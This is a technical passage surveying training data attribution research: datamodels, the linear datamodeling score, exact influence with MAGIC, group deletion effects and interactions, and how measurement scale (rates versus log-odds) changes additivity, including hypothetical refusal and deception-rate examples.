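Next, Ilyas and colleagues removed deliberately chosen images from the full training set. For each test photograph they chose 30 sets, using five selection methods and six sizes from 10 to 1,280 images. Two methods selected the images with the highest or lowest datamodel coefficients. The other three selected the images nearest to the photograph according to older attribution scores or a network's internal features. They predicted the effect of each removal by adding up the removed images' coefficients.

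Predicted and actual effects had a correlation of 0.96 on CIFAR-10 and 0.90 on FMoW. The test was demanding in one respect because the datamodels were fitted using much smaller training sets, consisting of random halves of CIFAR-10 and random three-quarters of FMoW.

The datamodels also helped find small sets of images whose removal flips a prediction. For each of 300 random CIFAR-10 test photographs, the search went as follows:

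1. Remove the 10 training images with the largest coefficients, retrain several networks and average their margins on the photograph.
2. Repeat with 20 images, 40 images and so on.
3. Estimate by interpolation the number of removals at which the average margin reaches zero, and add 20 percent to be safe.
4. Remove that many images, retrain and check that the networks now misclassify the photograph on average.

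The last check succeeded for more than 90 percent of the photographs. For about half of them, the estimated set had at most 250 images. The earlier figure of under 200 comes from the paper's introduction. For a fifth of the photographs, fewer than 40 images were enough. The best of the older selection methods needed more than 600 images to flip the same fraction. Changing the labels of training images was more effective than removing them, and 35 mislabeled images were enough to flip half of the photographs.

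Retraining confirmed the flips, so they do not depend on the datamodel being right. The set sizes are upper limits, because a search that ranks images one at a time could miss a smaller set whose members interact. If a photograph's margin is barely above zero, a small set can flip the prediction even when thousands of other images also support the correct answer.

### What the correlations support

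The correlation above 0.99 is weaker evidence of additivity than it appears, because it pools easy photographs, which have a high margin in almost every network, with hard ones. Suppose the photographs' average margins have a standard deviation of 3, while each photograph's margin has a standard deviation of 0.3 across subsets. A predictor that used only each photograph's average margin, and no information about the training set, would then have a correlation of 0.995. The pooled correlation therefore does not show whether the relationship is linear within each photograph, though Ilyas and colleagues plotted three random photographs separately and saw a linear relationship in each.

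Later data suggest that part of that number comes from differences between photographs. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, trained a similar network on 300 random halves of CIFAR-10, with 40 seeds for each half. For the median photograph, the variance between seeds was 3.43 times the variance between subsets. Averaging 100 networks reduces this ratio to 0.034, so even a perfect predictor would have a correlation of only 1/√1.034, or about 0.98, with the averages for that photograph. If the noise was similar in the original experiment, a correlation above 0.99 was impossible for a single typical photograph.

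Seed noise also affects how we should read the datamodels' errors. Ilyas and colleagues compared the average squared error on single networks with a floor, which is the error of a predictor that gives the exact expected margin for every subset and is wrong only because of the seed. If the variance between subsets is set to 1, the floor is 3.43, and a predictor that gives the same average margin for every subset has an error of 4.43. A datamodel that missed half of the variance due to data would have an error of 3.93, only 15 percent above the floor, so an error must be very close to the floor to show that a datamodel captures most of that variance.

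The same noise helps explain why the lasso penalty mattered so much. Datamodels fitted without the penalty to all 300,000 networks did worse than penalized datamodels fitted to 10,000. By the standard formula for regression, estimating 50,000 coefficients from 300,000 outcomes this noisy adds an error of about 3.43 × 50,000/250,000, or 0.69, even if the true function is exactly additive. The penalty reduces this error but does not remove it, so a fitted datamodel's misfit reflects both interactions and errors in the coefficients.

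Random halves are also typical training sets. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images of each class, and a random half nearly always contains between 2,400 and 2,600 of them. Almost any smooth curve looks straight over such a narrow range. If a margin equaled the natural logarithm of the number of images of the correct class, a linear datamodel would explain about 99.99 percent of its variance across random halves. But it would predict that cutting the class from 5,000 images to 100 lowers the margin by about 2, when the true drop is 3.9.

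The chosen removals cover a wider range, but correlation still doesn't show whether the predicted effects are the right size. If every actual effect were half the predicted sum, the correlation would still be 1. Predicted and actual effects also both tend to grow with the number of images removed, which raises the correlation when sets of different sizes are combined. Even without these problems, a correlation of 0.90 leaves 19 percent of the variance unexplained.

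The experiment itself also provides some evidence of interaction. If margins were exactly additive, an image's coefficient would be the same at every sampling rate, because its influence would be the same in every training set. Ilyas and colleagues also fitted datamodels to subsets of 10, 20 and 75 percent of the CIFAR-10 images, and found that different rates worked best for different kinds of removal. For one photograph, the 10 percent datamodel gave its largest coefficients to a group of near-duplicates that the 50 percent datamodel missed. Estimation error may explain some of these differences, but redundancy among images would produce the same pattern.

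Ilyas and colleagues did not claim exact additivity. They listed misspecification, the possibility that the best datamodel is not linear, among the limits of their predictions. They also wrote that they had very little justification for expecting a linear function to work so well, and they left open why it did.

### The linear datamodeling score

Most later work doesn't fit datamodels, because few researchers can afford hundreds of thousands of training runs. Instead, attribution methods estimate each example's influence from one or a few trained models, and researchers use a smaller number of retraining runs to check the estimates. The standard check is the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which Park and colleagues introduced in 2023 along with an attribution method called TRAK. Computing it takes four steps:

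1. Draw random subsets of the training data, all of the same size.
2. Train models on each subset and measure the outcome on one test example.
3. Predict the outcome for each subset by adding up the scores of the examples it contains.
4. Compute the rank correlation between predictions and outcomes across subsets, then average it over test examples.

The LDS compares subsets separately for each test example, which avoids the main problem with the headline correlation. The maximum LDS is 1, and random scores get about 0.

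The LDS also gives a lower bound on additivity. The best linear datamodel correlates with the outcome at least as strongly as any other additive predictor, and the square of its correlation is the additive (degree-one) share of the variance. An LDS of 0.9 therefore implies that at least about 81 percent of the variance is additive. This figure is approximate because the LDS uses ranks, but Vary and colleagues found that rank and ordinary correlations differed by at most about 0.02 across 220 settings.

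A low LDS, however, does not put an upper limit on additivity. The behavior may be interactive, in which case even the best scores cannot predict it fully. At *p* = 1/2, for example, an additive predictor's correlation cannot exceed 0.82 for the AND rule or 0 for XOR. But the behavior may also be perfectly additive and the scores wrong, or the measured outcomes may be too noisy.

Vary and colleagues calculate that noise between seeds divides the true correlation by √(1 + λ/*R*), where *R* is the number of training runs averaged per subset and λ is the variance between seeds divided by the variance between subsets. The table applies this formula to the noise they measured on random halves of three datasets. They fine-tuned BERT and GPT-2, which are small language models, on question-answering examples and Wikipedia text.

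| Model and data | λ | Highest possible correlation, one run per subset | Highest possible correlation, five runs per subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier, CIFAR-10 | 3.43 | 0.48 | 0.77 |
| BERT, QNLI | 0.19 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| GPT-2, WikiText-2 | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.96 |

On CIFAR-10, then, noise alone could limit the LDS to 0.77, even if the behavior were perfectly additive and the attribution scores were perfect. Noise matters much less on GPT-2, where the influence-function method EK-FAC had an LDS of 0.464 with five runs per subset. Correcting for noise raises this only to about 0.48, so the remaining gap between that and a perfect LDS of 1 must come from inaccurate attribution scores, interactions or both.

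### Exact influence with MAGIC

Removing the error in the scores is one way to distinguish the effects of poor scores from those of interactions. Ilyas and Engstrom did this with MAGIC, which computes the exact derivative of the outcome with respect to every example's weight. Older influence-function methods only approximate this derivative in neural networks. TRAK, for example, replaces the network with a simpler model that is linear in the parameters.

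MAGIC works backward through the training run, starting with the derivative of the outcome with respect to the final parameters. At each step, it calculates how a slight change in a training example's weight at that step would have altered the outcome, then carries the derivative back to the parameters before the step. An example's influence is the sum of its contributions over all steps. In practice, the calculation takes three to five times as much compute as training the model, and it must be repeated for each test example.

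Ilyas and Engstrom also fixed every random choice in training to remove seed noise. They then retrained without a random 1 percent of the training data and compared the actual loss on test examples with MAGIC's predictions. The LDS was 0.96 for an image classifier on CIFAR-10. It was 0.97 for Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, which they fine-tuned on roughly 300,000 instruction examples and tested on multiple-choice exam questions. On the same tests, older methods scored 0.25 on CIFAR-10 and did no better than chance on Gemma-2B.

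All of these methods predict by adding up fixed scores for the training examples, so if interactions had caused the older methods' poor predictions, MAGIC would have failed too. For small random removals, the older methods' problem was therefore mostly that they estimated influence poorly, although they were also somewhat disadvantaged because they aim to predict average behavior across seeds. By the squared-correlation rule, at least about 92 percent of the variance was additive for the image classifier and 94 percent for Gemma-2B.

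The correlation between MAGIC's predictions and the actual outcomes fell as Ilyas and Engstrom removed more of the training data, up to 20 percent. They attribute this to curvature, which makes a derivative taken at the full training set less accurate farther from it. The decline is evidence of interaction, because if the outcome were exactly additive, errors in MAGIC's scores would lower the correlation by the same amount whatever fraction of the data was missing. But the decline does not show how large the residual is, because a linear datamodel fitted to subsets with 20 percent missing might predict them better than MAGIC's derivatives do.

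Removing only 1 percent of the data also makes interactions hard to detect. The effect of removing two examples together shows up only when both are missing, which happens for any given pair in about one in 10,000 random removals. If single-example effects stay about the same size, the ratio of pair variance to single-example variance is proportional to *q*(1 − *q*), where *q* is the fraction removed. Pairs that account for 2 percent of the variance when 1 percent of the data is removed would then account for about 25 percent when 20 percent is removed, and 34 percent when half is removed. MAGIC's near-perfect scores are thus compatible with large interactions across training sets that differ by more than 1 percent.

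The results also depend on training being smooth, which means that a small change in the weights of the data changes the derivative only slightly. Many standard training procedures are not smooth, and Ilyas and Engstrom note that additive methods cannot predict them well. With a fixed seed, tiny changes to the data can change the result of such a run unpredictably, so variation that would otherwise count as seed noise counts as interaction. They therefore used modified procedures. One workaround is to train the model for a few hundred steps and then study only the influence of data used after that point.

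### Language models in 2026

MAGIC takes too much compute to run for thousands of test examples, and the faster methods that researchers use on language models score much lower. *STRIDE* (Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues, 2026) reports some of the best results for pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text. STRIDE uses small adjustments to the model's internal activations instead of derivatives. It learns one adjustment for each of many subsets of the training data, to imitate the effect of training on that subset. It then measures how the adjustments change the prediction on a test example and uses the lasso to divide those changes among individual training examples.

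Dagli and colleagues tested STRIDE on four models with 286 million to 1.38 billion parameters, using 256 subsets and 500 test examples. Its LDS was between 0.158 and 0.179, higher than any other method they compared. The next best method, AirRep, scored between 0.141 and 0.159 on the three models where running it was feasible. Scoring documents by the words they shared with the test example gave an LDS between 0.084 and 0.095.

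The fine-tuning experiments used a model with half a billion parameters and four datasets. STRIDE scored 0.24 on Alpaca, 0.16 on Tulu, 0.19 on FLAN and 0.40 on SafeRLHF. AirRep scored higher on FLAN (0.21) and SafeRLHF (0.46), although the SafeRLHF comparison used only five subsets.

An LDS of 0.17 means that at least about 3 percent of the variance is additive. The additive share could be far larger, but STRIDE's design makes it impossible to tell. Dagli and colleagues assume that influences add, and they penalize the learned adjustments when a sum of individual influences cannot explain their effects. They acknowledge that the remaining error combines real non-additivity with inaccuracies in the adjustments. Seed noise could also lower the LDS, but for noise alone to reduce it to 0.17 when the additive scores are perfect, the variance of the noise left in each subset's outcome would have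 to be about 34 times the variance between subsets. That much noise is conceivable in pretraining, where one random sample of web text may be much like another.

In STRIDE's pretraining results, only 53 to 56 of more than a million training examples had nonzero influence on a typical test example. These counts come from a lasso fit, so they are as weak a guide to how many documents matter as the nonzero coefficients of a lasso datamodel.

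Independent evidence suggests that poor estimates are a large part of the problem. Schoenegger and Roth (2026) compared 12 attribution methods on seven fine-tuned language models and five tasks in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*. Methods that relied on different kinds of information, such as gradients, internal activations or shared words, agreed little about which training examples mattered. If a behavior is additive, each example has one correct influence, so methods that rank the examples very differently cannot all be accurate.

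*GRASP* (2026) argues that summing scores is itself unreliable for pretraining data with duplicates and clusters of related documents, so it adds a term for interactions between training examples. The argument is plausible because duplicates are the standard case of redundancy, but a higher LDS after this correction could also come from the new term compensating for errors in the original scores.

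Fitting datamodels directly to retraining results gives a cleaner comparison because it does not rely on influence estimates from a single model. Heidari and colleagues fine-tuned the language model Qwen2-7B on different subsets of facts about sports and music. On new subsets, a linear datamodel explained 58 percent of the variance in the outcome, a datamodel that allowed interactions explained 67 percent, and an average of several such datamodels explained 73 percent. The gain suggests that interactions matter here, but its size is uncertain because the results varied between random splits of the data. Adding all pairwise interactions to the linear datamodel slightly reduced the variance explained, to 57 percent. When the number of training runs is limited, errors in estimating the extra coefficients can outweigh the benefit of including interactions, even if the datamodel has the right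 general form.

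## What happens when a whole group of examples is removed?

A developer who wants to change a model's behavior would probably delete a group of examples that have something in common, such as every document from one website or every conversation that scores high for deception, rather than a random half of the data. Tests on random subsets provide little evidence about the effect of removing a whole group, because a random half of the data almost never excludes every member of a group.

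### The average effect of a deletion

Saunshi and colleagues derived an exact formula for the average effect of deleting a group *G*. Draw a random training set at sampling rate *p*, take out whichever members of *G* it contains, and record how far the outcome drops. The average drop is

*p* Σ influence(*i*) − Σ (−1)^|*S*| (*p*/(1 − *p*))^(|*S*|/2) *f̂*(*S*).

The first sum runs over the units *i* in *G*, and influence(*i*) is the average influence of unit *i*. The second sum runs over every subset *S* of *G* with two or more units.

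The proof uses the Fourier expansion. Removing unit *i* sets *x*_i to −1, so its rescaled variable becomes −√(*p*/(1 − *p*)). Any term that involves a unit outside *G* still averages to zero, which leaves one term for each subset of *G*. The single-unit terms make up the first sum, which contains a factor of *p* because removing a unit changes a random training set only if the set included that unit, which happens with probability *p*.

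An additive model predicts only the first sum. The table compares it with the actual drop for the two-document rules at *p* = 1/2.

| Rule | Additive prediction | Correction from the pair | Actual average drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| AND | 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| OR | 0.5 | +0.25 | 0.75 |
| XOR | 0 | +0.5 | 0.5 |

As with leave-one-out influences, the sum is too large for AND and too small for OR.

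Larger groups contain many more subsets, so the correction can grow quickly. Saunshi and colleagues prove that its absolute value is at most √(*B*≥2)/(1 − *p*)^(|*G*|/2), where *B*≥2 is the residual of the best linear datamodel. At *p* = 1/2, this bound is 32 times the square root of the residual for a group of 10 units and about 10¹⁵ times for a group of 100.

The growth is exponential because only a fraction (1 − *p*)^|*G*| of random training sets lack all of *G*. Deleting *G* from random training sets gives the same mix of training sets as keeping only those sets. The residual is an average over all training sets, so it can be tiny even if the datamodel is badly wrong on this small fraction.

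The ten interchangeable copies of a document from the earlier example come close to this limit. At *p* = 1/2, a copy matters only when the other nine are absent, so its average influence is 1/512. The additive model predicts a drop of about 0.01 from deleting all ten, but the actual drop is 0.999. The correction is 0.989, close to the bound of 0.995, even though the datamodel's residual is only about 0.001.

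Real image classifiers behaved differently. Saunshi and colleagues note that when Ilyas and colleagues removed CIFAR-10 images, the effect grew in proportion to the number removed, or more slowly. The effect reaches the bound only if almost all of the interaction weight lies inside the deleted group, in the pattern that the OR rule produces. Interactions spread over many different sets of images would have a much smaller effect. The bound therefore shows how little a good fit on random subsets guarantees about the effect of deleting a chosen group, but it does not predict what that effect will be.

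### Why influence functions add up

Influence functions also predict that a group's effect is a sum, but for a different reason. Suppose training finds the parameters θ̂ that minimize the average loss over *N* examples. Let *g*_i be the gradient of example *i*'s loss at θ̂, which points in the direction that raises this loss fastest. Let *H* be the Hessian of the average loss, the matrix of second derivatives that describes its curvature.

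Now give every example in the group an extra weight ε. The new parameters, θ̂(ε), minimize

(1/*N*) Σ ℓ_i(θ) + ε Σ_G ℓ_i(θ),

where ℓ_i is the loss on example *i*, the first sum covers all examples and the second covers the group. Setting ε = 0 gives the original model. Setting ε = −1/*N* cancels the group's losses and gives the model retrained without it.

The gradient is zero at a minimum, so for every ε,

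(1/*N*) Σ ∇ℓ_i(θ̂(ε)) + ε Σ_G ∇ℓ_i(θ̂(ε)) = 0.

Differentiating this equation with respect to ε and then setting ε = 0 gives

*H* θ̂′(0) + Σ_G *g*_i = 0, so θ̂′(0) = −*H*⁻¹ Σ_G *g*_i.

Everything so far is exact. The standard estimate then makes two linear approximations:

1. It follows the slope θ̂′(0) all the way from ε = 0 to ε = −1/*N*, so the parameters shift by about (1/*N*) *H*⁻¹ Σ_G *g*_i.
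2. It treats the outcome *v* as linear in the parameters, so the outcome changes by about ∇*v* times this shift.

Together they give

change in outcome ≈ Σ_G (1/*N*) ∇*v*ᵀ *H*⁻¹ *g*_i.

This is a sum with one term per example, however strongly the examples interact, because both approximations are linear.

The first approximation misses an important part of the effect because it ignores the deleted examples' contribution to the curvature *H*. Without them, the loss is flatter in the directions they constrained, so the parameters move farther than the estimate predicts. For linear regression, which fits a line or plane to data, this error has an exact formula. *Most Influential Subset Selection* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2024) uses the classical result that removing one point changes a prediction by the influence estimate divided by 1 − *h*, where *h* is the point's leverage. Leverage is a number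 between 0 and 1 that measures how much the fitted value at a point changes when that point's label changes by one.

For *c* identical copies of a point, they prove that

(effect of removing all *c* copies)/(effect of removing one) = *c*(1 − *h*)/(1 − *ch*).

This ratio is always greater than *c*. If each copy has a leverage of 0.1, removing five copies has 9 times the effect of removing one, and removing nine has 81 times the effect. The ratio grows without limit as *ch* approaches 1. The copies are redundant because any that remain help hold the line in place. Hu and colleagues use the term "amplification" for this excess over the sum of the individual effects.

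### Right order, wrong size

Earlier results gave some reason to think that summed influences might work well enough in practice. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, tested them on logistic regression, using five datasets for tasks such as detecting spam and recognizing handwritten digits. For each dataset they built 1,700 groups containing between 0.25 and 25 percent of the training examples. Some groups were random, but in most the examples had something in common, such as similar features, the same class or a large influence on one test example. They then retrained the model without each group.

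The predicted and actual effects had rank correlations between 0.89 and 0.99. The predictions were usually too small, often by a wide margin, so the method was better at ranking groups than at estimating the size of their effects. Some of the correlation probably reflects group size, because the largest groups were a hundred times the size of the smallest and larger groups tend to have larger effects.

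Most of the error came from ignoring how deleting examples changes the curvature of the loss. When Koh and colleagues used a Newton step, which recalculates the Hessian without the deleted examples, the estimates were close to the actual effects in most of their tests. They also constructed artificial data for which the summed influence and the Newton estimate had opposite signs. The good rankings therefore depend on the datasets they tried. They could not fully explain why the rankings were good, and they left open whether the same would hold for neural networks.

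Basu, You and Feizi (2019), in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, tried to correct the size error by adding a second-order term to the estimate of how the parameters shift. The term is zero when the average curvature of the group's losses equals that of the whole dataset, and otherwise it grows with the fraction of data removed. For logistic regression on handwritten digits, the new estimate improved the correlation with retraining by at least 15 percent for groups drawn from a single class. For a small neural network on the same digits, neither estimate correlated significantly with retraining.

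### Finding the most influential group

Investigators often want to find the group of *k* examples whose removal has the largest effect, not just predict the effect of removing a given group. Ranking examples by their individual effects finds this group if the effects add, but if the examples interact, the group may contain none of the top *k*.

For example, suppose a linear regression includes two identical points, A₁ and A₂, each with a leverage of 0.45, and two other identical points, B₁ and B₂, each with a leverage of 0.1. Removing one A changes a prediction by 1, and removing one B changes it by 2. If the two pairs don't affect each other, the formula for copies gives the following effects.

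| Points removed | Sum of individual effects | Actual effect |
|---|---|---|
| B₁ and B₂ | 4 | 4.5 |
| A₁ and B₁ | 3 | 3 |
| A₁ and A₂ | 2 | 11 |

Ranking points by their individual effects selects the two B points, although removing the two A points together has more than twice the effect. The individual effects in this example are exact, so better estimates of them would not help.

A common remedy is to remove the example with the largest effect, refit the model, recalculate the remaining effects and repeat. This also fails here. It removes B₁ and then B₂, because removing B₂ now changes the prediction by 2.5, compared with 1 for either A. It never removes an A, because the large effect appears only when both are gone. Hu and colleagues prove that amplification between copies can make both methods fail in this way.

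Stepwise search does help with the opposite problem, which Hu and colleagues call cancellation. Two points may each have a large effect in the same direction, yet removing both may change the prediction less than removing only one. Ranking would select both points, but stepwise search can detect after the first removal that removing the second would undo some of the change. In their experiments with linear regression, logistic regression and a small neural network, stepwise search found groups with larger average effects than ranking did at every group size they tried.

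*Approximations to worst-case data dropping* examines a similar problem, whether dropping less than about 1 percent of the data could reverse a statistical study's conclusion. In one simulated dataset, 1,000 points follow a downward trend, and ten more lie far to the right and much higher up. The line fitted to all 1,010 points has a slope of 0.52, but removing the ten outliers changes the slope to −0.99.

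Two additive methods failed to isolate the ten outliers, one using influence functions and the other using the exact effect of removing each point alone. Each selected a mixture of outliers and ordinary points as the ten most influential. Both also wrongly predicted that the slope would stay positive, although it did stay positive when the points they selected were removed. Stepwise search selected exactly the ten outliers.

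The failure comes from masking. Removing any one outlier has little effect because the other nine keep the line tilted. The paper proves that as two outliers close to each other move away from the rest of the data, the sum of the effects of removing each one alone shrinks to zero, even when removing both changes the slope substantially.

The same thing happened with real data. In a study of 65,539 mouse cells, removing 172 (0.26 percent) changed the sign of the relationship between the activity of two genes. The additive methods could not reverse it even by removing 656 cells. In a sample of 340 house sales, the additive methods did not identify three houses with swimming pools whose removal reversed the relationship between pool size and price.

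Stepwise search succeeded in all of the paper's realistic tests and failed only on artificial data designed to make it fail. But the tests covered only linear regression with a few variables, where refitting is fast. On simulated data with 75,000 points and 50 variables, stepwise search took about 75 seconds, compared with 0.05 seconds for adding up exact individual effects. For a language model, each refit is a training run, so removing 1,000 documents one at a time would take about 1,000 runs.

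These failures also limit what the linear datamodeling score can show. Hu and colleagues ask whether a high score reflects accurate attribution or just agreement with the score's assumption of additivity. The score is still informative about random subsets, but a random half of the data will almost always include some of the ten outliers. A method can therefore predict those halves well and still miss the effect of removing all ten.

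### A correction for pairs

Heo and colleagues developed an estimate that includes interactions without a search through groups. They kept the linear approximation for the parameters but replaced the one for the outcome, which in their case is the loss on held-out examples. Write *u*_i = *H*⁻¹*g*_i, so that removing example *i* shifts the parameters by about *u*_i/*N*, and let *H*_v be the Hessian of the outcome. Expanding the outcome to second order gives

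change in outcome ≈ (1/*N*) Σ ∇*v*ᵀ*u*_i + (1/2*N*²) Σ κ(*i*, *j*), with κ(*i*, *j*) = *u*_iᵀ *H*_v *u*_j.

The first sum is the usual influence estimate. The second covers all pairs in the group, including each example paired with itself. If the outcome curves upward in every direction, κ is positive when two examples shift the parameters in similar directions and negative when the directions are opposite.

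For logistic regression with labels 0 and 1, they show that

κ(*a*, *b*) = (σ_a − *y*_a)(σ_b − *y*_b) × similarity(*a*, *b*),

where *y* is an example's label, σ is the probability that the model gives to label 1, and similarity is a weighted product of the two examples' features. The factor σ − *y* is negative for an example labeled 1 and positive for an example labeled 0. For two similar examples, κ is therefore positive if the labels match and negative if they differ. If the model gives both examples a probability of 0.8, for instance, the product of the two factors is 0.04 when both labels are 1 and −0.16 when one of them is 0.

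Adding examples to the training set reverses the sign of the first sum but not of the second, because the shift appears twice in each κ. A positive κ therefore raises the predicted loss. If two similar examples with the same label each lower the loss, together they lower it by less than the sum of their separate effects, so they are redundant. If they have different labels, together they lower it by more than that sum, so they are complementary. But these terms fit only examples that lower the loss. If both examples raise the loss, a positive κ means that together they raise it by more than the sum of their separate effects.

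The correction also leaves out some interactions. It is zero whenever the outcome is linear in the parameters, as a linear regression's prediction is. It would therefore miss all of the amplification between identical points, which comes from the change in *H* when they are removed. Heo and colleagues do not model that change.

They tested the estimate on six combinations of dataset and model, ranging from logistic regression on handwritten digits to a nine-layer network on CIFAR-10. For each, they chose 50 groups, retrained without each group, and compared the actual change in held-out loss with the predicted change. The new estimate had the highest rank correlation with retraining in all six, up to 0.67 higher than the usual influence estimate. Adding Basu and colleagues' correction to the new estimate either barely changed the correlation or lowered it substantially.

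Every group within a combination had the same number of examples, usually 400, so differences in size could not inflate the correlations as they may have in the 2019 tests. But Heo and colleagues deliberately chose groups that would be hard for additive methods, each made up of a random example and the examples with the most similar model outputs. The gain shows that interactions matter when the deleted examples are very similar, and it would probably be smaller for more varied groups. With only 50 groups, each correlation is uncertain by roughly 0.1.

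### Choosing data for a language model

Selecting training data raises the same problem in reverse, because the examples with the highest scores are often similar to each other. Heo and colleagues tested this with the language model Llama-3.1-8B. For each of seven tasks, they selected 13,534 examples, or 5 percent, from a pool of about 270,000 instruction examples and fine-tuned the model on them.

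The additive method chose the examples with the best individual influence scores. The interaction-aware method chose examples one at a time, lowering the score of any candidate that overlapped with those already chosen. Both methods used the same gradients and differed only in this pairwise term. The table gives scores out of 100, averaged over five runs.

| Task | Additive selection | Random selection | Interaction-aware selection |
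|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 19.4 | 46.8 | 52.7 |
| AQuA (algebra) | 20.6 | 24.7 | 30.9 |
| ARC-Easy (science questions) | 88.7 | 90.0 | 90.4 |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 48.7 | 56.5 | 63.4 |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 77.4 | 77.5 | 79.4 |
| ECQA (general common sense) | 69.5 | 69.9 | 71.2 |
| SQuAD (reading comprehension) | 76.9 | 75.8 | 79.9 |
| **Average** | **57.3** | **63.0** | **66.9** |

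Additive selection did worse than random selection on six of the seven tasks, although school mathematics accounts for more than two thirds of the gap between their averages. Interaction-aware selection beat random selection on all seven. The extra calculation took only about 0.07 GPU-hours per task, after 31 GPU-hours of shared preparation.

A smaller experiment suggests why additive selection did so badly. Heo and colleagues selected a few hundred handwritten digits from a pool of 5,000. The additive method took most of its digits from a few classes, and a network trained on them did worse than one trained on a random selection. The interaction-aware method covered the classes about as evenly as random selection did.

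Redundancy among the top-scoring examples therefore probably explains the language-model results as well. But Heo and colleagues did not retrain Llama with and without particular pairs of examples, so we can't tell from the scores whether the estimated interactions were accurate. A simpler rule that favored varied examples might have produced some of the same improvement.

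## How far does the answer depend on what is measured and how?

A behavior can be additive on one scale and interactive on another, even when the models and the data are the same. Whether it is additive also depends on how much of the data pool a typical training set contains, whether researchers remove single examples or whole sources, and the order in which the model sees the data.

### Rates and log-odds

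Suppose a model's log-odds of refusing a harmful request are −4 + 0.8*n*, where *n* is the number of refusal demonstrations (sample conversations in which the assistant refuses) in its training set. Each demonstration adds exactly 0.8 to the log-odds. The table shows how the refusal rate changes as a developer removes demonstrations from a set of ten.

| Demonstrations | Log-odds | Refusal rate | Drop from removing one more (percentage points) |
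|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.0 | 98.2% | 2.1 |
| 9 | 3.2 | 96.1% | 4.4 |
| 8 | 2.4 | 91.7% | 8.5 |
| 7 | 1.6 | 83.2% | 14.2 |
| 6 | 0.8 | 69.0% | 19.0 |
| 5 | 0.0 | 50.0% | 19.0 |

Removing one of the ten demonstrations lowers the rate by about 2 points, so adding up five such effects predicts a drop of about 11 points, but removing five lowers it by 48. Measured by the rate, the demonstrations are therefore redundant when all ten are present. They are complementary when starting from none, because the first demonstration raises the rate by only 2 points and the first five together raise it by 48. Both interactions come from the S-shaped curve that converts log-odds into rates.

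Saunshi and colleagues proved how extreme this effect can be. They studied unusual test examples that a model classifies correctly only if it has seen enough closely related training examples. In the simplest version, a behavior appears when the training set contains more than half of a group of relevant documents. When the sampling rate *p* is above 1/2, random training sets nearly always contain more than half of the group, so adding or removing a single document almost never changes the behavior.

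Deleting several documents makes it much more likely that the number present falls to the threshold. If *n* documents are available, the chance that exactly *j* of them are present is C(*n*, *j*)*p*^*j*(1 − *p*)^(*n*−*j*), where C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* documents from *n*. Taking one document away multiplies this chance by

((*n* − *j*)/*n*)/(1 − *p*).

Near the threshold, *j* is about half of *n*, so the factor is about 1/(2(1 − *p*)), which is greater than 1. The factor compounds with each deletion, so according to the lemma, deleting *m* documents has at least (1/(2(1 − *p*)))^(*m*−1) times the average influence of deleting one of them. The proof treats the factor as constant, which is accurate only while the deleted documents are a small fraction of the group.

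For example, with 100 relevant documents and *p* = 0.8, the average influence of one document is about 4 × 10⁻¹¹, so an additive model predicts that deleting 40 documents lowers the behavior's frequency by about one in a billion. The actual drop is 79 percentage points, because a random training set then contains an average of 48 of the remaining 60 documents, and the behavior requires at least 51.

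The interaction disappears if the threshold is gradual and the measure is the log-odds. Let *a* be the fraction of the relevant documents that are present, and let the rate be 1/(1 + e^(−α(*a* − β))), where α sets the steepness of the curve and β its midpoint. The log-odds are then α(*a* − β), so each document present adds the same amount, and the influence of any group is exactly the sum of its members' influences. The refusal example has ten documents, α = 8 and β = 0.5.

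This corollary holds by construction, because log-odds undo the S-curve that Saunshi and colleagues assumed. It shows that a measure that levels off can create interaction where none would otherwise exist, but not that real behaviors are additive in log-odds. Saunshi and colleagues suggest that the corollary may partly explain the nearly linear CIFAR-10 results, because those results measure the margin, which, like log-odds, does not level off.

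Ilyas and colleagues chose the margin partly to avoid this problem. More than 30 percent of the CIFAR-10 test photographs were either always right or always wrong across all their models, so a datamodel of correctness would have had no variation to explain for those photographs. They also trained 200 networks on one random subset and checked whether each candidate measure was normally distributed across them, which would suit least-squares fitting. The margin was, but correctness, the probability of the correct class and the loss were not. The margin was a sensible choice for fitting datamodels, but it means the experiment's evidence for additivity applies to margins, not error rates.

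*Annual Research Review*, a review of research on developmental disorders, points out that changing the measurement scale can reverse the direction of an interaction. Suppose a model deceives users 1 percent of the time when trained on neither of two documents, 5 percent when trained on only one, and 15 percent when trained on both. In rates, the interaction is 15 − 5 − 5 + 1 = 6 percentage points, so the documents are complementary, but in log-odds it is −0.44, so they are redundant.

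If one document reverses another's effect, as in XOR, no change of scale that preserves the order of outcomes can remove the interaction. For milder interactions, *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* gives a rule from epidemiology: if two factors both affect an outcome, the effect of one must vary with the other on the additive scale, the multiplicative scale or both.

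### Which scale matters for deception?

The rate of deception matters to anyone who cares how often a model deceives people, because the number of deceptions is the rate times the number of conversations. Suppose a chatbot deceives users in 100 of every million conversations, and two data sources each add 2 to the log-odds of deception. Either source alone raises the count to about 740 per million, and both together raise it to about 5,400. The sources do not interact in log-odds, but adding their separate effects on the count would predict only about 1,400.

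Removing one source prevents about 4,700 deceptions per million conversations if the other source stays, but only about 640 if the other is already gone. The log-odds effect is 2 in both cases, so a developer deciding whether to pay for removing a source needs the counts.

Epidemiologists face the same choice of scale when two risk factors cause a disease. *Moving from two- to multi-way interactions among binary risk factors* favors the additive scale for public health, because health services must treat any extra cases that the combination causes. *Assessing Additive Interactions between Protective Factors* also considers the additive scale more suitable for allocating treatments, but notes that guidelines suggest reporting both scales. *Annual Research Review* prefers the multiplicative scale for studying mechanisms in which one cause acts after another. For rare outcomes, the multiplicative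 scale is almost the same as the log-odds scale.

A reasonable compromise is to fit a datamodel in log-odds, where a sum is more likely to work, and convert its predictions into rates. The conversion has to be done separately for each prompt, because effects that are perfectly additive in the log-odds of every prompt can look much smaller, and interactive, in the log-odds of an overall rate. For example, suppose a model has log-odds of −4 on half of the prompts and 4 on the other half, so that its average rate is 50 percent. A document that adds 0.8 to the log-odds on every prompt raises the average rate to only 51.6 percent, which changes the log-odds of the average by only 0.06.

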